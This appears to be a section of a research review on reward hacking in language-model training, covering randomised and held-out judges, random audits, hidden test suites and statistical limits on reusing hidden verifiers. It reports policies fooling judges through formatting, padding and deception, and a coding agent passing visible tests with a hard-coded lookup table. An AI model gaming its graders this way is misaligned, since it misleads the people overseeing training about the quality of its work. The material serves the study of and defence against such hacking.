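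If people respond before the rule is drawn, an adversary can force the learner to make at least Δ/4 times as many mistakes as the best fixed rule, where Δ is the largest number of changes available to any one person. With 100 possible changes, that is at least 25 times as many. If people respond after seeing the drawn rule, and the adversary fixes the sequence in advance, the learner can use a method whose excess mistakes over T rounds grow only in proportion to T^(2/3), so the excess per round approaches zero.

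The learner occasionally announces that it will accept everyone. Nobody then has a reason to change their data, so the learner sees the true data and can work out how every possible rule would have performed. Ahmadi and colleagues explain that this is possible because the people being classified are not fully opposed to the learner, since they want to be accepted, whereas the adversary wants the learner to make mistakes.

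This benefit probably does not carry over to reinforcement learning. A policy doesn't start each episode with honest data that it can leave unchanged, and its habits persist when a particular answer gets no reward. In GRPO, accepting every answer in a group makes every advantage zero. Training also usually has no separate adversary choosing the tasks, so there is less to gain from cooperating with the policy against one.

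Most of this research also assumes that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly, although Podimata (2025) points out in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* that people rarely have full information about such rules. A policy learns gradually from rewards, so it responds to the average effect of a hidden draw even if nobody tells it the probabilities. Designers need to keep drawing judges as planned, but they don't need to convince the policy that they will.

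The models also usually assume that cheating lowers the cheater's utility. In Braverman and Garg's example, imitation lowers it by 0.5, which allows the rule to treat genuine and fake qualifications differently without encouraging imitation. If imitation didn't lower utility, any rule that gave nobody a reason to imitate would have to accept both groups equally often. A policy that can add a persuasive phrase without losing any reward is close to this case. Randomising the judge reduces the reward the phrase brings, but the policy still has a reason to add it unless some judges mark it down.

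### Random and sequential judges in training

*LASeR* provides the most direct evidence. It uses a bandit algorithm to choose a reward model for each batch. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B with a pool of four 7-billion-parameter reward models, and compared the bandit with choosing a model at random for each batch, rotating through the models in a fixed order, and averaging all four scores. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on tests of common-sense reasoning (StrategyQA), mathematics (GSM8K) and general knowledge (MMLU).

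| How the reward models are used | StrategyQA | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 84.37 | 71.99 | 67.85 | 74.74 |
| Fixed order | 83.90 | 72.94 | 68.02 | 74.95 |
| Mean of all four scores | 82.96 | 70.94 | 67.04 | 73.65 |
| Highest-ranked single model | 84.29 | 73.16 | 67.15 | 74.87 |
| Bandit | 85.96 | 74.75 | 68.24 | 76.32 |

The random draw and the fixed order did about as well as the single reward model that ranked highest on a public benchmark. Both beat the mean by about a point, although in theory a random draw and the mean should be equivalent. The training method probably explains some of the difference, because the researchers used the scores only to decide which of two answers was better and then trained on those preferences. A reward model with a wide range of scores can dominate a mean, but it has no extra influence when it alone picks the better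 answer. Small differences may also be due to chance.

On open-ended instructions, a GPT-4o judge preferred the policy trained with the bandit to the one trained with the random draw in 78% of comparisons, to the one trained with the fixed order in 71%, and to the one trained with the mean in 73%. These results do not suggest that the random draw beats the mean on these tasks. Training with the fixed order took about three times as long as with the bandit. These results do not measure how far the policies exploited their reward models, because the researchers did not track training scores against true quality.

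The bandit chooses the reward model with the highest value of

c·θ_k + α √(cᵀ A_k⁻¹ c),

where c is a numerical summary of the prompts and θ_k records how well reward model k has worked on similar prompts. The second term favours reward models that the bandit has tried less often on such prompts. A reward model has "worked well" if the policy's training loss is low, which happens when the policy learns to separate the preferred answers clearly from the rejected ones.

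This gives the policy some influence over which reward model scores it. A simple bias, such as a preference for longer answers, may be easier to learn than a subtle preference for correct ones. If the policy separates answers by a margin of 2 under the biased reward model and 0.5 under the other, the main part of the loss is 0.13 and 0.47 respectively, so the bandit will favour the biased one. The policy also computes the summary c with its own weights, so training changes the information that the bandit uses.

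Training does not reward the policy for steering the bandit, so the policy's influence over selection is weaker than if it chose its own judge. The selection could still drift towards judges that are easy to exploit, even though the bandit gave the best results in these experiments. Designers could limit the drift by guaranteeing every judge a minimum share of the batches and choosing judges by how well they match known outcomes.

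No training run published in 2026 appears to have tested judges chosen at random. *AgentTune* (2026), a system for training agents that use tools, picks the judge's prompt at random on each call so that a policy can't fit itself to one prompt. But its documentation recommends the judge mainly for evaluation, because calling it for every answer in training is slow and adds little. The product-listing study described earlier found that changing only the prompt leaves many errors in place.

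### Random audits

Designers can also use randomness to decide when to run an expensive check. Suppose a hack earns a if it passes the cheap verifier and nobody audits it, and c if an audit catches it. An honest attempt earns h on average. If the designers audit each passing answer with probability q, the hack earns (1 − q)a + qc, which is less than h when

q(a − c) > a − h.

The left side is the chance of an audit times the loss from a hack that is caught, and the right side is the gain from one that nobody checks.

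Li and colleagues trained a policy on programming problems where it could pass by writing its own test function. A pass earned 3.5 and a program that ran but failed earned 0.5. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time and otherwise earn 0.5, they average 1.1, so an uncaught hack earns 2.4 more than an honest attempt does on average. If a caught hack gets the ordinary failing reward, getting caught lowers its reward by 3, and the designers must audit more than 80% of passes to make hacking worse than honest attempts. If a caught hack gets −2.5, getting caught lowers its reward by 6, and auditing more than 40% is enough.

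With the heavier penalty, the share of passes that must be audited to deter hacking is half the failure rate of honest attempts. Auditing a third of passes therefore deters hacking only on problems that the policy can solve honestly more than about a third of the time. Li and colleagues' results fit this. When they audited a third of passes at random with that penalty, hacks rose from about 24% of answers at the start to between 46% and 56% after 30 to 40 steps.

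Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first worked much better. In GRPO, a hack that passes when most of its group fails has a large advantage. By the paper's formula, the advantage is 3.75 if the hack is the only pass among 16 answers and 0.97 if eight answers pass. Auditing these groups first brought hacking close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs, with about half as many audits. The policy's behaviour affects which groups are audited first, but a hack that hides in a group with many passes also has a smaller advantage.

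In standard GRPO, a very large penalty can't make up for very rare audits, because GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 16, no advantage can fall below −3.75, however large the penalty. An extreme penalty on one caught hack also gives every other answer in the group, including uncaught hacks, a small positive advantage. Rentschler and Roberts, who nearly stabilised their policy with known answers on 1% of problems, avoided the limit on advantages by not dividing by the standard deviation.

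The best audit rate also depends on what the policy claims. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, study students who report their own exam scores, which resembles a policy that grades itself. Anyone who reports at most γ receives γ without an audit. A higher report t faces an audit with probability

(t − γ)/(t + ξ),

and anyone whose verified score differs from the report receives −ξ. A liar then earns exactly γ on average, which an honest student gets anyway. With γ at 0.3 and no negative grades, a report of 0.9 needs an audit 67% of the time. If a liar can receive −1, that falls to 32%, and a report of 0.5 needs an audit only 13% of the time.

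Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule achieves both fewer audits and a lower average overstatement of grades, as long as honesty is always a best response, honest students are never penalised and the maximum penalty is fixed. The drawback of auditing less is that students with true scores below γ receive grades that are too high. With the score distribution of the American SAT, auditing 20% of students kept the average overstatement below 5% of the grade, without negative grades.

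This rule requires that the audit always give the true score and that students know their own true scores. If a policy's true score is 0.6 but an audit reads 0.55, the rule punishes an honest report. For noisy audits, Meir and colleagues propose a gentler rule that audits a report t with probability t. An unaudited report earns t + 0.25, and an audited one earns 2s − 0.75, where s is the audit's result. A policy with a true score of 0.6 earns 0.61 on average by reporting it and 0.52 by claiming 0.9. But the gentler rule audits half of all reports if true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the audit must still be right on average. If the audit tends to overrate the same answers as the training judge, the policy can earn more by producing those answers and reporting their inflated scores.

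## Hidden judges and hidden tests

A held-out judge measures the gap between the training score and an independent one, so that someone can stop the run, go back to an earlier version of the policy or repair the training judge. Unlike random assignment, rotation and ensembles, the held-out judge doesn't change which answers earn a reward, so a policy that earns rewards by padding its answers will keep padding them.

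One judge may simply be stricter than the other, so the change in the gap matters more than its size. Let T be the training judge's average score and H the held-out judge's, each measured at two moments in training. The improvement that the held-out judge doesn't confirm is

(T₂ − T₁) − (H₂ − H₁).

If the training judge's average score rises from 0.60 to 0.90 and the held-out judge's rises from 0.50 to 0.55, the unconfirmed improvement is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. Any constant difference in strictness between the judges cancels out because the calculation compares their increases, not their scores.

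Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, shows that without such a check, a training judge's approval can be a poor guide to accuracy. Small Qwen policies were trained on school mathematics against language-model judges that could not see the correct answers. In all 12 policy-judge pairings, acceptance rose, but accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. This is partly because the policies had little room to improve. Directly rewarding correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by only 5.4 points and had no detectable effect on the smaller one.

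A hidden check can also provide evidence that a training judge is reliable. Arunkumar and colleagues kept their exact score for access-control explanations out of the reward but applied it to every answer. This score revealed the padding that one flawed verifier had encouraged. When a language-model judge supplied the reward instead, the true score kept pace with that of a policy trained on the exact score. The researchers could not have distinguished these two cases from a rising training score alone.

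### Unseen questions are not enough

Developers usually test a model on questions it has not trained on. This reveals whether the model has memorised answers, but if the training judge also grades the test, it can't reveal tricks that work on that judge. Write T(old) and T(new) for the training judge's average scores on training questions and unseen ones, and H(new) for a held-out judge's average on the unseen ones. Then

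T(old) − H(new) = (T(old) − T(new)) + (T(new) − H(new)).

Held-out questions measure the part in the left-hand brackets, and only a held-out judge measures the part in the right-hand brackets.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a policy that passed the test on unseen questions by accident. Qwen3-4B was trained on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and GPT-4o set the reward by comparing each answer with the correct one. GPT-4o also graded the policy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions not used in training. After about 400 steps, judged accuracy on SimpleQA jumped from about 5% to about 95%. On HotpotQA it rose from about 30% to about 95%, so comparing scores on training questions with scores on unseen ones would have revealed nothing. The other 15 runs in the same project looked normal.

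The policy had not learned more facts. At the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the policy's answers to 150 SimpleQA questions as correct, but only 6.7% of all the answers contained the correct answer or its main words. 85% of the answers GPT-4o accepted contained neither. Su doesn't explain why this sample gave 31.3% when the training curve had reached about 95%, but the judge was badly wrong in either case.

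The policy had learned a layout with headings, bullet points and a section labelled "Key context". To test whether the layout explained the scores, Su had another model reformat the answers without changing their content, then asked GPT-4o to grade them again.

| Qwen3-4B policy | Answers containing the correct answer | Judged correct | Judged correct after reformatting by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
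| Before training | 8.0% | 5.3% | 20.0% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | 6.7% | 31.3% | 30.0% |
| Trained on a mixture of tasks | 10.0% | 4.7% | 22.0% |

Reformatting alone roughly quadrupled the untrained model's score. It had no effect on the score of the policy trained on HotpotQA, which already used a layout that the judge favoured. The error was also consistent, with judged accuracy varying by only about one point over five repeated gradings, so averaging several gradings from this judge would not have helped.

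GPT-4o made these mistakes with the correct answer in its prompt. Giving a judge a reference answer therefore doesn't make it a ground-truth check if a language model still decides whether the response matches that answer. Su later switched to a much shorter judge prompt and has not seen the problem since. However, the new judge is again used for both training and evaluation, so a policy that learned to exploit it would score well on both.

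A held-out judge can also help show whether the training reward is causing the hacking. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a large Qwen vision-language model as a judge only at evaluation time, and gives it the image and a reference response. The paper compares the rate of hacking this judge finds in all the policy's answers with the rate in those that the training reward scored above the policy's earlier answers to the same questions. If the judge found hacking in 20% of all answers but in 40% of the higher-scoring ones, the reward would be favouring hacked answers.

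### A panel outside the training loop

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, made the most detailed use of a held-out panel in their rubric experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-7B against a single judge, either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, and the reward was the share of a rubric's weight that the judge credited. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 used the same rubrics to mark the policy's answers to 300 test questions.

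Before training, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of the medical criteria and 24% of the scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B disagreed on 8% of each. To find out how much of the policy's progress came from such errors, the researchers defined

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN,

where the sums run over all criteria for all test questions and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel members reject it, and 0 otherwise. If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the exploitation rate is 40%. Counting only new credits focuses the measure on what the policy has just learned.

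| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini, as judge, wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria, so even at the start the medical rate was much higher than its ordinary errors would suggest. Its mistakes were much more common among the credits that the policy had just gained. More capable policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did not help, as the medical rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

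An exploitation rate can rise because the policy exploits the judge more or because it has fewer real improvements left to make. HealthBench, an external benchmark with criteria written by doctors, showed that the answers of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini had become worse. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain, although its training score was still rising. With GPT-OSS-120B, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that level.

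Stopping too late lowered the panel's score only modestly. Across the three policy sizes, the version with the highest training score got a panel score between 0.45% and 1.81% lower than the version the panel rated highest. There was only one training run for each combination of judge and policy.

The researchers sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion required several things and the answer included only some. In 35%, the judge inferred something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in almost the same proportions. A stronger judge given the same marking task may therefore make the same kinds of mistakes, but less often.

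The panel was not clearly more accurate than GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge. The researchers compared each model's verdicts with those of medical and scientific experts, on a scale that weights passes and fails equally. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B about 80 and GPT-4o-mini about 75. The 15–28% exploitation rates under GPT-OSS-120B may therefore include many of the panel's own errors. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is stronger because the exploitation rate under it rose during training and HealthBench scores also fell.

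The researchers also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They showed the policy the rubric, C, had it write ten answers to each question, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

Δ = average of (log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, C)) per token.

As Δ approaches zero, the policy writes more as it would if it could see the rubric. In every run, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. This probably works because the original model, when shown the rubric, already wrote better answers than any trained policy wrote without it, so those answers were a good standard to aim for. The method assumes that the rubric is sound.

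### When the hidden panel shares a flawed rubric

The panel could detect when the training judge had misapplied the criteria, but not problems with the criteria themselves. To look for such problems, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the same three models to compare the original model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they were not.

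Without the rubric, the panel members rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers had become almost three times as long. The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% for avoiding errors or other faults. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could be misleading. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the criteria about inclusion to 42.5%, while its performance on the others fell slightly.

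The judges who compared answers without a rubric were still instructed to mark down padding and false claims, and to prefer a short accurate answer to a long one with several errors. The result therefore shows that two reasonable standards disagree, but doesn't prove that the original model was better. Even so, a loss of factual correctness in medical answers is serious under almost any standard, and scores from a hidden panel that applied only the rubric would have risen steadily.

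HealthBench can miss the same problem because about three quarters of the weight in its criteria also rewards inclusion. Its high score for this policy is therefore weak evidence that the answers were better overall. A stronger training judge reduced the harm. In the ratings without a rubric, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

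### Hidden tests for code

Coding agents often write more code than anyone can read, so developers rely on tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programs to write from scratch, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run a visible test suite in which each test covered one feature. Tests in a hidden suite combined those features, as real use would. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test might do both in one query. The paper measured reward hacking as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

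The agents passed almost all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but their pass rates on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between the two rates was larger for weaker models and tended to grow with program size. Its 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and some small programs also had large gaps.

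In the most extreme case, OpenAI's Codex agent had to write a C compiler. It stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line lookup table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose between programs by visible score, so it kept the lookup table. Choosing by hidden score would have kept the real compiler, but a hidden test gradually becomes less reliable when it is used repeatedly to choose between programs.

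Such deliberate cheating was rare. More often, the parts of a program worked separately but not together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. Even honest work can produce a gap between visible and hidden scores. If each feature works 95% of the time and a hidden test needs four of them, the program will pass about 81% of such tests, which is a gap of 14 points. The gap therefore measures how far the visible score overstates the program's quality, whether or not the agent cheated.

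Showing the agents some tests of combined features reduced the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but raised it on the C compiler by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that more visible tests help when an agent has the ability but lacks the feedback, and can backfire when the task is too hard for it.

A hidden suite is especially useful when it covers something nobody thought to test. Zhao and colleagues ran SpecBench on a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had developed under human supervision with a different suite of more than 900 programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of its hidden ones. Almost all the failures involved invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. The development suite had contained only valid programs.

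Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, hid more tests of the same kind, which was less useful. They gave three coding agents 154 hard problems from programming contests and hid a random 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten. The agents could read and edit the rest. Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. On review, seven were reward hacks, three were heuristics (shortcuts that give the right output for many inputs without solving the problem), and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

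Three more heuristics passed every test, including the hidden ones. Hidden tests drawn at random from a narrow suite cover no wider a range of cases than the suite does, so a program that always returns 0 for large inputs will pass them if 0 is nearly always the right output in the suite. A heuristic that is right on 95% of a suite's tests will pass ten randomly chosen hidden tests about 60% of the time, while one that is right on 80% will pass all ten only 11% of the time.

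A language-model judge that read the code did better. On well-specified problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest program and missed no known case of hacking or heuristics, so the hidden tests added little. This comparison included only 12 confirmed cases, and the researchers assumed that most submissions no method had flagged were honest. They also note that judges have done worse on larger codebases. Hidden tests cost less to run than a judge, and an agent can't use persuasion to pass them. On the well-specified problems, no program with hard-coded outputs passed all the hidden tests, so Gabor and colleagues suggest using the tests as a filter before calling a judge.

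### When the policy also fools the hidden judge

In March 2026, researchers at Meta and Yale reported in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that policies had learned to fool a judge they never trained against. This held-out judge, GPT-OSS-120B, first rated about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those ratings. Some of these smaller judges gave a rating directly, while others reasoned first, which they had learned to do by imitating GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning. The researchers then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps, while GPT-OSS-120B scored the policies' answers to 1,000 unseen prompts.

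The hidden judge worked as intended when the training judges did not reason. Most policies reached the top training score of 9, but their held-out scores eventually fell. Larger training judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

With the reasoning judges, both scores rose. The held-out score climbed slowly at first and much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read roughly 100 answers from the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found it was consistently deceiving the judge instead of doing what users had asked. They rewrote the held-out judge's instructions several times to target the deception, but it still gave the deceptive answers high scores.

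The same kind of answer also got inflated scores on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that uses different prompts and has GPT-4.1 compare two answers instead of rating one. On creative writing, the Llama policy had a win rate of 89.6% and ranked above Gemini 2.5, but on hard technical prompts its win rate was only 39.1%. Another policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, reached 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard technical prompts, about level with OpenAI's much more capable o3 model.

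The training judges had learned to imitate the reasoning of the held-out judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which helps to explain why it failed. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without this imitation, the policies fooled only the training judges, and the policies' held-out scores fell. Yet for the judges with 4 billion parameters, agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on ordinary answers hardly changed, at 85.1 instead of 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect. In another test, a judge that did not reason received rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B, and its agreement was 89.7. The held-out judge still exposed the policies trained against this rubric-based judge. Close agreement between two judges therefore doesn't mean that they share the weaknesses a policy will exploit.

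Copied reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 was not used to train the judges. However, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI. Arena-Hard can also use Gemini 2.5 as its judge, but the researchers chose GPT-4.1, so it is unclear whether the deception would have worked on a judge from another company. The deception also depended on the policy, since the two Qwen policies scored much lower on Arena-Hard.

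### What makes a hidden verifier independent

A hidden judge needs different weights from the training judge and should preferably share no training data or reasoning with it. Different weights alone are not enough. In Zhou's self-play experiments, answers that had fooled a Gemma judge also raised a Qwen judge's false-positive rate from 35% to 62–64%.

Different grading criteria can reveal problems that a new grading model would miss. The Scale AI panel reversed its preference when it stopped using the rubric, even though its models stayed the same. The hidden tests in SpecBench revealed more than those in EvilGenie because they tested how features worked together. Designers choosing criteria for a hidden check should therefore consider what the training reward leaves out, such as errors, unnecessary length or invalid inputs.

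Giving the verifier different evidence makes deception harder because the policy controls less of what the verifier sees. *The Verification Horizon* compares three kinds of judge for code that produces web pages. When the judge worked from source code or fixed screenshots, policies learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. The third judge had a browser open the page and carry out a planned series of clicks, scrolls and form entries, then assessed recordings of the results. The policy trained with this judge scored higher on test tasks, and its output stayed about the same length. The judge still read the source code, so the policy could have influenced it through the code, but code that did nothing useful on the page received a lower score. The Qwen Team used this judge for training, where a policy has far more opportunity to find a judge's errors than with a held-out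 judge.

After comparing about 150 verifiers for robots, *No Free Checker* concludes that the cheaper and more frequent a verdict is, the less a high score reveals about the task. A hidden verifier runs so rarely that designers can use checks that would be too expensive or far too slow for training, including human review. In each of Scale AI's medical runs, the training judge had to mark about a million answers (five passes through 12,519 questions, with 16 answers each time), while the panel marked roughly 6,000 (300 at each of about 20 checkpoints). In the Meta and Yale study, reading about 100 answers revealed a deception that both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 had missed.

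## How a hidden verifier wears out with use

A held-out judge's scores aren't used to update the policy directly, but they still shape training if designers act on them. Suppose designers save 20 checkpoints (copies of the policy from different points in a run) and keep the one with the highest hidden score. If all 20 are equally good and pass about half of 1,000 hidden prompts, chance moves each pass rate by about 1.6 points. If the errors are independent, the winner's score is about 3 points too high on average. Neighbouring checkpoints give similar answers, so the real excess is usually smaller. But a new run that starts from the winner still inherits a policy that happened to suit those 1,000 prompts.

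Choosing one of 20 checkpoints reveals at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information about the hidden set. If designers instead check the hidden score 20 times and stop at the first bad result, they can stop at any of the 20 checks or never, so early stopping reveals at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4, bits.

Reruns after a failed audit leak more information, because designers change the prompt or reward in response to each result. Twenty pass-or-fail results can form about a million patterns, and each pattern could lead to a different final policy. Reruns also give a bad policy more chances to pass by luck, just as resubmitting does for a wrong answer. If a bad policy has a 5% chance of passing each audit, the chance of at least one pass in ten independent attempts is about 40%.

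A hidden judge loses its independence as soon as designers use it as a reward, because it then becomes a training judge. Designers can cause much the same loss indirectly by adjusting the training judge until it agrees with the hidden one, a risk that the Meta and Yale experiments illustrate.

### The cost of 100 queries

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues began the general study of this problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). A query is any question answered from the hidden data, such as what share of the prompts a checkpoint passes. Queries are adaptive if earlier answers influence later queries.

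Let n be the number of hidden prompts and k the number of queries. The error ε is the difference between a policy's pass rate on those prompts and the rate the same judge would give it on an unlimited supply of similar ones. If the designers choose all k policies before seeing any hidden score, the chance that any of the k errors exceeds ε is at most

2k exp(−2ε²n),

as Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show by adding up a standard bound for each query. Setting this chance to δ and solving for ε gives

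ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n).

With 1,000 prompts, 100 queries and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the calculation runs as follows:

1. 2k/δ = 200/0.05 = 4,000.
2. ln 4,000 = 8.29.
3. 8.29/2,000 = 0.00415.
4. The square root is 0.064, so every score is within about 6 points.

A single query would have a margin of 0.043, so the other 99 add only about 2 points.

Now suppose that each query gets a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the policy passed an audit, and the designers use it to decide what to test next. There is one possible first policy, two possible second policies, four possible third ones, and so on. Over 100 queries that makes 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 policies they might have tested, and the guarantee has to cover them all. Replacing k with 2¹⁰⁰ gives

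1. ln(2 × 2¹⁰⁰/0.05) = 73.0.
2. 73.0/2,000 = 0.0365.
3. The square root is 0.19, or 19 points.

The margin now grows with √(k/n) instead of √(log k/n). If the designers see the exact pass rate each time, each query has 1,001 possible answers, and the same method gives a margin of 0.59, too wide to be useful.

These are worst-case guarantees, but a simple attack does produce the √(k/n) growth. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes it for a test with yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits k random answer sheets, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept sheet matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and voting amplifies the advantage. With 1,000 hidden labels, 100 random sheets give a combined score of about 57%, and 1,000 sheets give about 71%. On new questions, the same method would still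 be right half the time.

Ordinary analysis can have this effect without any attack. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones with random labels. They picked the 500 variables that seemed most predictive, using the hidden set to confirm each choice, and built a classifier from them. It scored over 63% on the hidden set, although no classifier could really do better than 50%.

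### Two ways to reveal less

Their remedy, Thresholdout, uses the hidden set mainly to confirm results from the training set. It works like this:

1. Compute the average for a query on both the training set and the hidden set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, after adding a little random noise to the threshold, return the training average.
3. If they differ by more, return the hidden average with fresh noise added, and deduct one from a budget.
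4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

An analyst whose results hold up learns only that the two averages are close. Because of the noise, changing any one hidden example would barely alter the answers, so the analyst can't tune a model to individual examples. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set if few of those queries overfit.

However, the theorem requires about 4.1 million hidden examples for 100 queries, a margin of 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of three. In the experiment with random labels, Dwork and colleagues used a threshold of 0.04 and noise of 0.01, well below what the proof requires, and still got a valid estimate from 10,000 examples. When they made 20 of the variables slightly predictive, the method still found a good classifier.

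Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where only the best entry matters:

1. Start with a best score of zero.
2. Score each new entry on the hidden set.
3. If it beats the best score by more than a fixed step, publish its score, rounded to the nearest step, and make that the new best.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

With a step of 0.1, the best score can improve about ten times at most, so nearly all queries reveal only that the entry was not clearly better. Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees the best score to within 0.33 for 100 entries and 1,000 prompts. That margin is wide, but it rises only to 0.38 for 10,000 entries.

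A practical version sets the step automatically at s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the new entry and the best one. If the new policy and the best one get different verdicts on 200 of 1,000 prompts, s is about 0.45 and the new one must win by more than 1.4 percentage points. This version has no proof, but it withstood the random-sheet attack on 4,000 labels, while an ordinary leaderboard became badly biased. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, later added noise to both the comparison and the published score. With this change, ten times as much data shrinks the guaranteed error by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 2.2, ignoring logarithms.

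### Rules for a held-out judge

Both methods need someone other than the designers, or a program they cannot inspect, to hold the prompts and decide what to report.

Thresholdout suits monitoring. The monitor first measures how much stricter the hidden judge is and subtracts the difference from later training scores. Suppose the training judge starts at 0.60 and the hidden judge at 0.50. When the training score reaches 0.75, the expected hidden score is 0.65. If the actual hidden score is 0.63 and the threshold is 0.04, the monitor reports 0.65 and leaves its budget unchanged. If the training score later reaches 0.90 but the hidden score is 0.55 instead of the expected 0.80, the monitor reports 0.55 with added noise and deducts one from the budget. It needs to make this correction only when the hidden score is too far below the expected score, since the concern is false improvement.

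The Ladder works well for choosing between checkpoints or reward designs. The monitor reports a new winner only if it clearly beats the current one, and otherwise the designers keep what they have. The designers should not see the losing versions' scores or which prompts those versions failed.

Audits can follow a simpler rule from the 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues, which caps the number of failures. If designers retire the hidden set after the third failed audit, at most two audits have failed before any policy is tested. For 100 audits, this reduces the number of possible policies from 2¹⁰⁰ to 166,750 and the margin on 1,000 prompts from 0.19 to 0.09.

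### Why more prompts do not correct a judge

All these guarantees concern chance patterns in a finite sample. A hidden judge's total error has two parts:

hidden score − true quality = (score on these prompts − score on all similar prompts) + (score on all similar prompts − true quality).

More prompts shrink only the first part. With 100,000 prompts instead of 1,000, the margin for 100 fixed queries falls from 6.4 points to 0.64. But if the judge gives padded answers 5 extra points, it does so on every prompt. Suppose one checkpoint has a true quality of 70, and another has a true quality of 68 but pads its answers. The judge's average scores for them will approach 70 and 73, so a larger sample makes designers more likely to keep the worse one.

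Noise and budgets don't correct this either. The Ladder would publish the padded checkpoint as a clear improvement, and Thresholdout would confirm it if the training judge also scored padding highly. The theory therefore applies most directly to hidden tests with known answers, where the first part makes up nearly all of the error. For a judge, designers can use the theory to work out how many prompts they need and how often they can reuse them, but not whether repeated selection is favouring policies that exploit the judge.

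### What happens under repeated exposure

Public benchmarks have worn out much more slowly than the worst case allows. Thousands of papers have reported results on the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, often after extensive tuning. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes how researchers built new test sets for both by the original procedures. Every model they tested, old or new, scored substantially lower on the new test, but models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one. Small differences between the old and new images are a more likely explanation for the drop than reuse. Reuse should have hurt newer models most, because their designers had more time to adapt to the old test, but on CIFAR-10 the newer models lost less.

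The textbook gives two possible reasons for this resilience. Models tend to get the same examples right, so thousands of them produce far fewer patterns of correct answers than thousands of random answer sheets would. Researchers also tend to publish only clear improvements, which works a little like the Ladder.

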